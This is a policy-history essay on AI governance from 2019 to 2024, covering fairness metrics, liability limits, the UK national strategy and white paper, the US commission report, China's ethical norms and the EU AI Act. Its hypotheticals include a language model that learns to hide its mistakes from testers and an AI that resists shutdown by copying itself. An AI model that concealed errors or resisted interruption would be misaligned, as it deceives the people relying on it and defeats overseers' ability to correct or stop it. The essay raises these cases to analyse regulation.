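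In its white paper, the European Commission was more confident that people decide what AI pursues. It wrote that humans "determine and programme the goals" for which a system should optimise, and that developers largely define and constrain its behaviour. Developers do choose the numerical target for training, but that choice doesn't necessarily determine what the trained system does.

### Where the language of fairness came from

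By 2020 most governments that wrote about AI ethics shared a vocabulary. Its main international source was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to DFKI's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD's 36 members, mostly rich countries, and six other countries adopted it in May 2019. India was not among them, but a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes India, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

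NITI Aayog had written about fairness a year before the OECD, and an expert group advising the Commission had listed "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among its requirements in April 2019. The OECD Recommendation made this language official across continents but did not define fairness, which appears in a list of values that also includes dignity, privacy, equality and social justice.

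The OECD has since revised the Recommendation twice but still has not defined fairness in it. Other changes are more relevant to advanced AI. The 2019 text defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", while the 2023 version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which can include objectives that nobody wrote down. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

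### Why "fairness" settles little

An example shows how much the missing definition matters. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 40 would. Suppose the bank can predict perfectly who would repay and approves exactly those applicants.

The predictor makes no mistakes about either group, so both error rates are zero. But it approves 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates is 40/60, or 0.67. The system is therefore fair if fairness means equal error rates, but it disadvantages group B if fairness means equal approval rates.

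More accuracy cannot resolve the disagreement, because the predictor is already perfect. To approve 50 people from each group, the bank would have to refuse ten in group A who would have repaid and lend to ten in group B who will default. Defaulting may also hurt those ten borrowers. But group B may have a lower repayment rate because of past discrimination in jobs or housing, and a bank that simply predicts repayment will prolong the effects of that discrimination. The bank cannot tell from the figures which consideration should prevail.

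Real predictors make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 10 percent of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 10 percent of those who would not, in both groups. It then approves 58 people in group A, of whom 54 repay, and 42 in group B, of whom 36 repay. The error rates are equal, but approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B, where 86 percent of approved applicants repay, compared with 93 percent in group A.

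None of the documents specified which of these measures to use. NITI Aayog treated unfairness as bias in the data, which developers should identify, assess and reduce case by case, and it called for more research and discussion. It recognised that existing data may contain biases that have grown stronger over time, but did not explain how developers would know when they had reduced bias enough.

The Commission's white paper used a legal standard, that AI in high-risk uses should not lead to "prohibited discrimination", and said developers might have to train it on data that adequately represented gender, ethnicity and other protected characteristics. This would help where a system performs badly because it was trained on too few examples of some group, but not in the case of the bank, whose data could represent both groups perfectly and still show repayment rates of 60 and 40 percent. The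 Commission's own examples of bias also use different measures. One compares predictions, for software that gave women and men different probabilities of reoffending. The other compares errors, for facial analysis that made more of them with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The bank's perfect predictor would look biased by the first measure but not by the second, because it makes no errors.

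Vought did not choose a measure of fairness either, but he told agencies to consider whether an AI application might reduce discrimination "as compared to existing processes". If the bank's human loan officers had approved 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, the predictor's ratio of 0.67 would be an improvement on their ratio of 0.5. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to replace the officers, but an agency that uses a different measure may reach a different answer, and a system can pass and still be far from fair by any standard.

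Governments have some reason to leave the choice of fairness measure open, since the right measure for a loan may be wrong for a cancer test, and sector regulators know their fields. But this makes it very hard to tell which systems a government committed to fair AI would reject.

### When the damage exceeds what any company can pay

Liability law deters companies by making them pay for damage, so it works only if they have the money. Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and its AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would benefit from a precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and a company that considered only its finances would spend no more than that on the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.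 *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to start-ups that sell AI legal advice, citing the legal economist Shavell's argument that parties disregard liability beyond their assets.

This problem arises whether or not the victim has to prove fault, so it affects every proposal from the period. India's proposal would have made it worse. Its safe harbours could excuse a developer from paying even the $10 billion, and its proportionate damages would stop victims from collecting a bankrupt company's share from a solvent one. Its actual-harm rule would prevent anyone from suing before harm occurred.

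The European Commission asked for views on compulsory insurance to compensate victims even if the liable person could not pay, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested compensation funds for claims that nobody could satisfy. These measures would work for the triage case, but insurers also have limited assets and cap what they will cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but treats catastrophic risk as a different matter.

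Nuclear power is the closest precedent, and the Commission mentioned it only in passing. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private insurance with a federal guarantee, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government pays last (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). The scheme reassured investors, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act also caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A scheme of the same size for AI would cover less than 1.5 percent of a $1 trillion loss, leaving the rest to taxpayers or the victims.

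Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a version of this for developers of frontier models. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not claim against others who had used or resold the model. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, but he does not regard insurance as a substitute for that regulation.

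The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends expanding punitive damages as another way to address uninsurable risks. Courts award these damages on top of compensation to punish and deter, and could in principle impose them after a smaller accident that might have become a catastrophe, while the company still existed to pay. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can judge how much worse they could have been. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts a similar difficulty for insurance, with disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

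The European proposals would also be hard to apply if people lost control of an AI system, because they placed strict liability on whoever controls the risk, and nobody would fit that description. A court could instead hold the company that released the system liable, but no judgment would compensate anyone after a disaster large enough to disable courts and insurers.

Rules that apply before harm occurs do not have this weakness. In the white paper that led to the EU AI Act, the Commission proposed such rules for high-risk applications, covering data, records, accuracy and human oversight. An application would generally count as high-risk if both its sector and its particular use were risky. Triage software would probably meet both conditions, while a hospital's appointment system would meet only the first. A very capable model that a developer is still testing in its own laboratory would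 normally meet neither, because it has no sector or particular use.

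## 2021: the UK strategy names AGI, and what the US and China said that year

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, is a ten-year plan to invest in research, skills and computing, spread the use of AI to every sector and region, and govern the technology in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public. Most of the text is about how to make Britain a "global AI superpower". The government also discussed liability and fairness, and wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

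The British government's strategy defined AI as machines that do work usually requiring human intelligence, especially those that learn from data how to do it. This definition covers AGI as well as narrow tools such as spam filters. Germany's government, by contrast, had limited its 2018 strategy to "weak" AI.

### Liability and fairness

The government gave several reasons why AI needs its own policy. One was that a system's autonomy raises "unique questions around liability and fairness", which increase with the complexity of the algorithm. The European Commission had explained the difficulty in more detail in 2020.

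The strategy's governance chapter does not return to liability, so the sepsis patient's family could not learn from it whom to sue. In Global Legal Post's *Innovation and opportunity*, a team from the law firm CMS, the company Holistic AI and University College London included liability among the questions the strategy left unanswered.

The government said more about fairness. It recognised that British law already contains several versions of the idea, in the Equality Act, data protection law and the financial regulator's guidance on treating customers fairly. If the bank that approved 60 applicants from one group and 40 from another were British, the equality regulator could ask whether the gap was unlawful discrimination. The data protection regulator could ask whether the bank had used people's information fairly, and the financial regulator whether it had treated its customers fairly,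 so the bank might satisfy one regulator and fail another.

The government also proposed, subject to consultation, to give organisations clearer permission to collect sensitive data for finding and reducing bias. This would be useful because a bank cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing its applicants' ethnicity. With that data, it would still have to decide whether to compare the groups' approval rates or error rates.

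### The passages on AGI

The UK strategy's first passage on AGI begins with the poor record of predictions about AI. The government wrote that since the 1950s, periods of hype had given way to "AI winters", while the promised results stayed "about 20 years away". It did not conclude that AGI was impossible or predict when it would arrive. It said that concern about safety and "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", even though AGI might seem like science fiction.

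The government would focus first on existing systems, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, to take seriously the possibility of AGI and "more general AI", and to direct AI in a peaceful, "human-aligned" way. This gave concerns about super-intelligent AI more weight in policy than the US National Science and Technology Council had in 2016, when it held that they should have little impact on current policy.

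For this passage, the UK government cited a 2016 article in *Technology Review* on existential risk, Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and a paper on AI ethics from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also co-wrote the article. The evidence that worry extended beyond the fringes therefore came largely from one eminent researcher, and a survey of researchers would have been more convincing.

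The passage ends with a less careful remark, that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". This suggests that AGI depends on consciousness, the same confusion that led the US Chamber of Commerce to dismiss fears of rogue AI in 2016.

The second passage, in the chapter on governance, contains the sentence about non-aligned AGI, then covers present dangers such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure. The government wanted to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". That wording separates misuse from faults in the AI, two risks that strategies often group under "safety".

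### What the government undertook to do

The table places the strategy's main commitments on the five levels of treatment.

| Matter | Position or action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and progress in AI | Set up "horizon scanning", a regular watch for new developments, to make government more aware of AI safety | Task assigned |
| Long-term safety | The Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, will coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks | Task assigned |
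| Catastrophic risk | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent it | Task assigned |
| Alignment | Direct AI in a human-aligned way; research on "AI theory" will support safety | Position stated |
| Liability | AI raises distinct questions that need a policy response | Position stated |
| Fairness | Consult on the use of sensitive data to detect bias | Task assigned |

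The strategy's three tasks on advanced AI differed in how clearly they assigned responsibility and set deadlines. Only the assessment of long-term safety had a named body in charge, and it was to include a check on the government's own technical expertise. The horizon scanning had a deadline of six months (six to twelve in the first online version). The work on catastrophic risk came under actions for the next 12 months "and beyond", so it had no fixed deadline.

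All three tasks would help the government understand the risk, but none would produce a method for controlling a very capable system, which is the aim of alignment research. The government came closest to promising such research in half a sentence, where it wrote that the "emphasis on AI theory" in a new National AI Research and Innovation Programme "will support safety".

UKRI, the national research funder, was to run the programme. The programme's five aims include foundational research on low-power AI, difficult kinds of data, interaction between people and AI, reasoning, and the mathematics behind AI. They also include work on making AI "responsible" and "trustworthy", but their description does not mention alignment or safety.

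Theory could help with alignment. If researchers understood why a trained model behaves as it does in situations its training did not cover, developers could predict more of that behaviour before releasing it. Andrew Critch of MIRI had asked for such a theory in 2016. But the same understanding could help developers build more capable models, and research on low-power AI would mainly make AI cheaper. The programme's contribution to alignment would depend on which projects researchers proposed and UKRI chose, much as it did at Canada's publicly funded institutes.

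The strategy expressed a hope for alignment research but does not appear to have funded it. Neither the passage on long-term safety nor any of the ten actions on governance includes a sum of money. Elsewhere the government listed more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, including £250 million each for AI in the health service and for connected and self-driving vehicles. According to a University of Birmingham commentary that autumn, it was still unclear whether the Budget would fund the research networks planned under the new programme.

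### The argument for sector-led regulation

In 2018 the government had agreed with a House of Lords committee that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI. It now gave four reasons for that approach:

1. The boundaries of AI harms are unclear. Many are ordinary harms, or extensions of them, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing.
2. Uses of AI are complex, so whatever a general law contained, someone would still have to work out the details for each harm and use.
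3. Regulators and industries have already begun to respond, and giving them the powers they need is quicker than agreeing on rules for every sector.
4. AI arrives together with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large platforms. Regulating the risky uses deals with all the causes at once and is simpler for innovators.

The British system was always partly cross-sector, because the regulators for data protection, competition and equality already covered the whole economy, alongside specialised ones for finance and medical products. Liability also falls outside the sector-led model, since courts decide most compensation claims under general rules of negligence and product liability. For example, a medical regulator can remove triage software from the market, but it cannot decide who must compensate the family of a patient harmed by it.

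The first reason is also in tension with the government's claim about autonomy. If AI raises distinct questions of liability and fairness, then some of its harms are more than extensions of old ones. The two statements are compatible, since the government wrote only that harms are "often" extensions of old ones, but the four reasons are about harms of that kind.

The government acknowledged four problems with its approach. Regulators might make inconsistent or contradictory demands, which would discourage firms from using AI in more than one sector. Their responsibilities might overlap, leaving firms unsure which regulator was in charge and letting some issues "fall between the gaps". Regulation might become too narrow if it grew around an existing framework such as data protection, which does not apply to the many AI systems that use no personal data. International bodies were also writing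 standards for AI in all sectors and might overtake a national effort.

The government therefore left three options open for a white paper, which it promised for early 2022 and published in 2023. It could remove rules that needlessly hindered innovation, keep the sector-led approach and give regulators more flexibility, or add principles or rules for AI in every sector to supplement the regulators' work. It did not rule out other options.

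### Whether the argument covers general AI

Suppose a developer trains a language model partly on human testers' approval, and the model learns to hide its mistakes because testers approve of answers that look right. A hospital uses the model to summarise patients' records, and a bank uses it to answer customers. The medical regulator finds that some summaries omit diagnoses and stops the hospital from using them. The financial regulator fines the bank for misleading people. Both regulators have dealt competently with the harm in their own fields, but the model still hides its mistakes, and only the developer can retrain it.

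The government's second reason holds for the summaries, since a medical regulator knows which omissions are dangerous. But the model had learned to conceal errors before any customer chose a use for it. If the developer also used the model for its own research, that use would have no customer and belong to no sector, though the model might be at its most capable there. The fourth reason has the same limitation, because a regulator cannot concentrate on the risky uses when the risk comes from the model itself, whatever its use.

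The third reason, speed, is valuable when early harms are small enough to learn from. A regulator can withdraw a faulty medical device after a few injuries and prevent the rest. If people lost control of an AI system, they might be unable to regain it, and the government did not name a regulator responsible for preventing this. The first reason does not clearly apply to loss of control, which is not an obvious extension of any harm that regulators already deal with. Even if AAAI was right in 2016 to compare it with losing control of any other autonomous machine, that machine's regulator would have no authority over a general model.

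The strategy can reasonably be defended. It is normal to study a risk before legislating on it, and nobody had built AGI in 2021. A law written that year would have had to define AGI, probably badly. The government did not claim that sector regulators could manage AGI, and gave the matter to the Office for AI and the security services.

But the Office for AI could not compel companies to act. The strategy does mention one power relevant to the whole industry: the National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine and block certain takeovers and investments. This would help keep a capable model away from a hostile buyer, but it would not make the model safer under its present owner. The first two options for the white paper would not have changed this. The third might have, but only if the new rules applied to developers as well as to the firms that use their models. General AI was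 a clear example of an issue that could fall into the gaps between regulators, but the government did not make that connection.

### General AI as an American goal

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had reported six months earlier and treated general AI mainly as something to work towards. It was tasked with recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, as NSCAI's *Preface* explains. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its recommendations to the president and Congress were not binding.

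NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that more general AI would have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security. It said breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States should not shy away from working towards systems with more human-like capabilities. The passage does not mention the risk that such systems might pursue unintended goals. The final report kept a section on the subject, in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, which opens with the same contrast as the draft between the narrow abilities of existing AI and those of people.

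The estimate of decades was bolder than it looks, because two pages earlier in the draft the commissioners had written that AI was difficult to forecast. Few people five years before, they wrote, would have predicted systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose. They did not explain why general AI should be easier to predict.

NSCAI said more about making AI do what its users intend. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, recommended more federal spending on robustness, meaning reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. It also called for research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, so that users could tell whether a system was "operating as intended". This overlaps with alignment research, because a developer who could follow a model's workings might discover a wrong goal before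 the model acted on it. The commissioners also judged existing testing methods insufficient and called for "an entirely new type".

The commission's reasons were practical and mostly concerned existing systems. It argued that soldiers and analysts may trust a machine too much or too little, and that if AI is unpredictable, commanders will not adopt it and Congress will not fund it. Researchers on general AI could use some of the results, but the commission did not propose the spending for that purpose.

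The chapter's guiding principle on human control is "the continued centrality of human judgment". This would be hard to apply. In the draft, the commissioners warned that nobody without AI could defend against machines making thousands of manoeuvres per second. At even a thousand per second, a person who takes two seconds to react is 2,000 manoeuvres behind. In such a case people can decide beforehand when to switch the system on and what it may attack, but they cannot review each decision, so their control depends on how well they predicted its behaviour.

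### Human control in China's ethical norms

China published its ethical norms for AI on 25 September 2021, three days after the British strategy. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, sets out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. One basic requirement is to "ensure that AI is always under human control". People must have the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or terminate an AI system's operation at any time. Another basic requirement is that humans are ultimately responsible.

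In the 2017 plan, the State Council wanted the *development* of AI to be controllable. The committee applied this demand to AI itself, with no exception for any kind of system. Taken literally, its wording would forbid anyone to build an AI that people could not stop.

The committee may not have had such an AI in mind. The basic norms do not mention AGI, and the rights that accompany the demand for control mostly concern customers dealing with unwanted services. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the long-term challenges that worried the country's leaders as threats to the economy, social stability and national security, such as unemployment and changes in social ethics. "Long-term" therefore meant something different in Beijing than in the British strategy.

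A right to terminate a system also doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. A user can close an app, but a system might be much harder to stop if it had copied itself to many computers or learned that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. Nick Bostrom's 2016 proposals to the White House included research on how to build AI that does not resist interruption. The basic norms require that AI can be interrupted but do not address this research, and the document has no penalties or enforcement procedure.

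The committee also used "fairness" more broadly than the British government. Besides avoiding bias and discrimination, it wanted society as a whole to share fairly in the benefits of AI and suppliers to offer alternatives to vulnerable people where necessary. Under this norm, an elderly patient who cannot use a hospital's booking app would have a complaint even if the app made no errors.

The British government named the risk of non-aligned AGI but did not require developers to keep their systems under control. The Chinese committee required control of every system but did not explain how to achieve it. The American commission recommended research that might help but did not connect it to general AI.

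### How readers took the British strategy

In *Innovation and opportunity*, an academic review with the same title as the Global Legal Post article, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document that presented a vision of innovation and opportunity, supported by a framework for trust. This is a fair description, because the government wanted investment and promised the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

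If the strategy was a signal to investors, the warning about non-aligned AI in its AGI passages did little to attract them, which makes it more likely that someone in government was really worried. But the warning placed no legal duty on any company, and an investor could read it and expect business to continue as before. The passages are good evidence that the concern had reached officials, but we can infer little from them about how much officials would give up to act on it.

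People who worry about existential risk welcomed the passages, and some of them discussed online why governments treat the subject as a matter of national security. The British government had promised to treat both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue", although a disaster that threatened all of humanity would affect every country. One suggestion was that national security has large budgets, and that getting some of that money for existential risk requires arguing that it threatens the nation. Another was that officials concerned about AGI need the cooperation of departments that put security first. A third was that ministers might find the work easier to justify to voters in those terms. These were guesses by outsiders, but the one about budgets is plausible because the strategy had given the work no money of its own.

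The terms a government chooses can affect what it does. Security services are used to dealing with hostile states and terrorists, so they are well suited to preventing the misuse of AI. They also tend to keep their methods secret. Loss of control may result from a friendly company's mistake, and a country would benefit if its rivals knew how to avoid the same mistake. The British government acknowledged that non-aligned AGI would bring unforeseeable changes "for the UK and the world", but it named no foreign government as a partner in its action on catastrophic risks.

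## 2022 to 2024: sector-led regulation and general-purpose models

The British government had promised a white paper for early 2022 but published it on 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had published a shorter policy paper in 2022, and many of the 130 or more organisations and individuals who replied wanted stronger central coordination. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), kept sector-led regulation and added a small set of principles for every sector, combining two of the options that the 2021 strategy had left open.

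### How the white paper's system worked

The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that a chatbot that answers a clothing shop's customers should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. It defined AI loosely, by two features that make regulation difficult, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a trained system may draw inferences its programmers did not foresee, which makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that a system may make decisions that no person expressly intended, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

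Regulation would then proceed in five steps:

1. The government issues five principles, which have no legal force. AI should be safe and secure; its workings should be open and explainable to a suitable degree; it should be fair; someone should be accountable for it; and people should be able to contest harmful results and seek redress.
2. Each existing regulator works out what the principles mean in its field and publishes guidance, jointly with other regulators where their fields overlap.
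3. The regulator applies the principles with the powers it already has. If a medical product is unsafe, for example, it acts under the law on medical devices.
4. A central function inside government keeps a register of AI risks across the economy, watches for new developments and checks whether the system works.
5. If the central function finds a serious risk that no regulator covers, it proposes a remedy, such as a wider remit for one of them or a new law.

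The government expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if regulators managed well without it. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies, and a regulator could have considered a principle and still decided that its sector needed no action.

The white paper illustrates the benefits with a fictional insurer that has delayed a pricing algorithm because it cannot tell which rules apply. Equality, data protection, consumer and financial law may all be relevant, and joint guidance from the regulators would help the firm comply with all of them. The guidance would not settle what fairness means, because the government left each regulator to describe fairness for its own field.

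### Liability and unlikely disasters

The UK government said legal responsibility should lie with whoever in the supply chain can best identify, assess and reduce the risk. But it declined to apply this rule, writing that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability". It worried that firms that only use AI might avoid it if they were liable for its faults, and that developers of general-purpose models (which the white paper calls foundation models) might innovate less if they were liable for how other people used them.

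The white paper includes a medical triage system among its examples of AI. The government noted that unclear liability for wrong advice could affect a patient's ability to get redress, a problem the sepsis patient's family would face. But it also wrote that its approach would not create new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". Under the fifth principle, it therefore promised the family clearer guidance on how to pursue existing claims, all of which were hard to win.

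The government gave the central risk function the job of monitoring "high impact but low probability" risks, and named existential risks from AGI and AI biosecurity risks as two of them. Like the 2021 strategy, this assigns a task, and the body responsible would at least look across all sectors. The passage doesn't estimate how low the probability is. An estimate would help in setting priorities, since even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that killed ten million people would mean 10,000 expected deaths.

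In a paragraph on general-purpose models, the government noted that developers were trying to "embed alignment theory into their models". It called this an important area of research and said it would work closely with researchers, but committed no money to the research in that passage. It considered specific rules for these models premature, though it suggested that companies might one day have to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

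### What the regulators planned, and with what money

In February 2024 UK ministers asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each regulator was asked to say what it was doing about the principles, which AI risks it saw in its field, whether it had the necessary skills, and what it would do in the next 12 months. The government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 that replied, from the Bank of England and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, to the regulators of nuclear safety, school inspections and legal services.

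The plans were at very different stages. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) describes the energy regulator, Ofgem, as only beginning its work. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO intended to report on its dealings with suppliers of AI recruitment tools and to include AI in audits of education technology. The financial regulators mostly relied on existing rules. Travers Smith's *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI* advises financial firms to expect questions about how they have identified, assessed and managed the risks of their AI.

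The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had one of the more concrete plans. Its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) explained that many AI products were in the lowest risk class, so manufacturers could sell them without an independent assessment. The MHRA intended to move many of these into higher classes. It was also about to open the AI Airlock, a test scheme for working through difficult cases with real products. It had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have about 7.5 within the year.

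The government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools, and on the same day announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs. An equal split of the £10 million among the 13 regulators would be about £770,000 each, although the fund was not reserved for them. The MHRA had a separate £10 million from the 2023 budget, which paid for two of its AI posts. The funding for regulators could help them do their existing work better, but could not give them authority over companies outside their remits.

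### One model in a clinic, a bank and a school

To see how the system would operate, suppose an American company trained the language model that learned to hide its mistakes from human testers, and British firms built three products on it. A clinic uses one to suggest diagnoses from patients' notes, a bank uses another to advise customers on loans, and a school uses the third to mark essays.

The clinic's product has a medical purpose, so it is very likely a medical device, which the MHRA regulates. By law, the manufacturer, here the British firm that sells the product under its own name, must control risks, keep records, monitor the product after sale and report safety incidents. If the product leaves out a diagnosis, the doctor can report it through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and the MHRA can make the manufacturer correct the product or take it off the market. The manufacturer cannot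 retrain the underlying model, but it can add checks, change its instructions to the model or switch to another supplier. All of this depends on the product's intended purpose. If the doctor had typed the notes into an ordinary chatbot that nobody sold for medical use, there might be no medical device for the MHRA to regulate.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would expect the bank's managers to explain how they had tested the product, and could penalise the bank if it misled customers. The ICO could examine the use of customers' data, and the equality regulator could act if the advice discriminated. The bank would have to answer to all three regulators, but would know only what its supplier had told it about the model.

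Schools have the least protection. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, stated that it "will not directly inspect the quality of AI tools" (Ofsted, 2024). It considers how AI affects matters it already inspects, such as safeguarding and the quality of education, and holds school leaders responsible for those effects. It expects them to satisfy themselves that a tool is safe, understand its suggestions, and find and correct bias and error. Head teachers are badly placed to do this with a model designed to produce convincing answers. Under 2025 guidance, reported in Schools Week's *Ofsted reveals how it will inspect schools' AI use*, inspectors still do not evaluate the use of AI directly.

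Each regulator can therefore act on the organisation in its field, but the fault is in the model. The MHRA might see a few missed diagnoses and the FCA a few complaints about loans. Ofsted might see nothing, because wrong marks with plausible comments are hard to notice. The central risk function might find the common cause by combining the reports. It could then recommend a change to a regulator's remit, but it could not order the American company to retrain the model. The government's new AI Safety Institute could test the model if the company gave it access, but it was not a regulator.

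Sector regulators get their powers from particular activities, such as selling a medical device, providing a financial service or running a school, and training a general-purpose model is none of these. A few British authorities could still regulate the developer on some matters, but their powers don't cover the goals a model learns in training. The Information Commissioner's Office can act if a company misuses personal data in training, and the competition regulator can act on unfair dealing. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company whose services are critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators set rules for those services.

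### Criticisms and the concession of February 2024

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing paper by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) at two British research centres, argued that sector-specific measures were necessary but not sufficient. If general-purpose systems kept improving quickly, it might be impossible to predict every risk from their use in different sectors, so the government would also need controls on how companies develop and first release them. The paper recommended exploring licensing, registration and liability for developers. It also noted an apparent divergence between the government's white paper, which was concerned with not stifling investment, and the prime minister, who regularly spoke about AI safety.

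The public consultation produced similar doubts. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's formal response to 409 written submissions, reports that nearly all respondents to the question agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles. But a majority disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively, and most thought the existing routes to redress were inadequate. They pointed out that AI harms are hard to identify and that going to court is expensive. Some proposed an AI ombudsman who could take complaints from any sector. Businesses, trade associations and unions were the largest group of respondents, so the results don't represent a cross-section of the public. If anything, this makes the result on liability more striking, since many of the respondents might have to pay.

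The UK government answered the criticism about gaps by pointing to its new central risk team and promising to review regulators' powers. It offered less on redress, saying only that regulators were already expected to clarify existing routes to redress and that its own work on liability was continuing. It did not take up the proposal for an ombudsman in that reply.

The government largely accepted the criticism about developers. It wrote that its approach "may miss significant risks" from highly capable general-purpose systems and leave their developers "unaccountable". It said that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that design and train these systems, and that the organisations using the systems might be unable to assess the risks.

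The response uses a fictional case to show the problem with liability. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign general-purpose model trained on biased employment data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would normally be liable, and it might be difficult to hold anyone else liable, although the firm knew less about the model than the other companies involved. This contradicts the white paper's rule that responsibility should lie with those best able to reduce the risk.

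The response was also clearer about advanced AI. Its glossary had entries for alignment and for AGI, which it defined as a theoretical form of AI that would equal or exceed people at most economically valuable work. It divided AI risks into societal harms, misuse and "autonomy risks", which included the possibility that AI agents might actively reduce human control. The government described the likelihood of autonomy risks as debated, and thought that testing, oversight and new responsibilities for developers would help address them.

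It did not yet impose those responsibilities. It expected every country to need binding rules eventually, and proposed to aim its own at the few companies with the most powerful general-purpose models. It would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they could do. But it would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and if it was confident that a law would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

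A good argument for this caution is that a law based on a poor understanding of the risk may regulate the wrong thing and be hard to change. But the government also gave a reason not to rely on voluntary measures for long, saying that intense competition pushes companies to release more capable systems and that their commercial incentives may not match the public good. If a company hides or misunderstands a danger, officials who cannot legally demand information may never be confident enough to act. The government promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but lost office in the July election.

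The government had meanwhile built up its own expertise. The technology department's AI team grew from about 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including staff at the AI Safety Institute. As part of the same reorganisation, the government dropped the separate name of the Office for AI, which had been responsible under the 2021 strategy for coordinating the assessment of long-term risks.

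### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its cross-sector law, the AI Act, in June 2024. The original version, which the EU has changed since 2025, sorts most AI systems by the risk of their use. This sorting is somewhat similar to the British approach, but the Act attaches legal duties to the categories.

| Risk tier | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Nobody may sell or use the system | Inferring pupils' emotions at school, except for medical or safety reasons |
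| High | The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight | Scoring a person's creditworthiness; marking that evaluates what pupils have learned |
| Limited | People must know that they are dealing with AI | A bank's customer service chatbot |
| Minimal | No new duties | A spam filter |

The clinic's diagnostic product would be high-risk if medical device law required an outside body to assess it. The school's essay marker would probably be high-risk too, so its supplier would have to show that it met the requirements before a head teacher saw it, whereas in England the school has to do that work.

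The larger difference is a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It imposes duties on the developer regardless of what its customers use the model for. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

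Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does.

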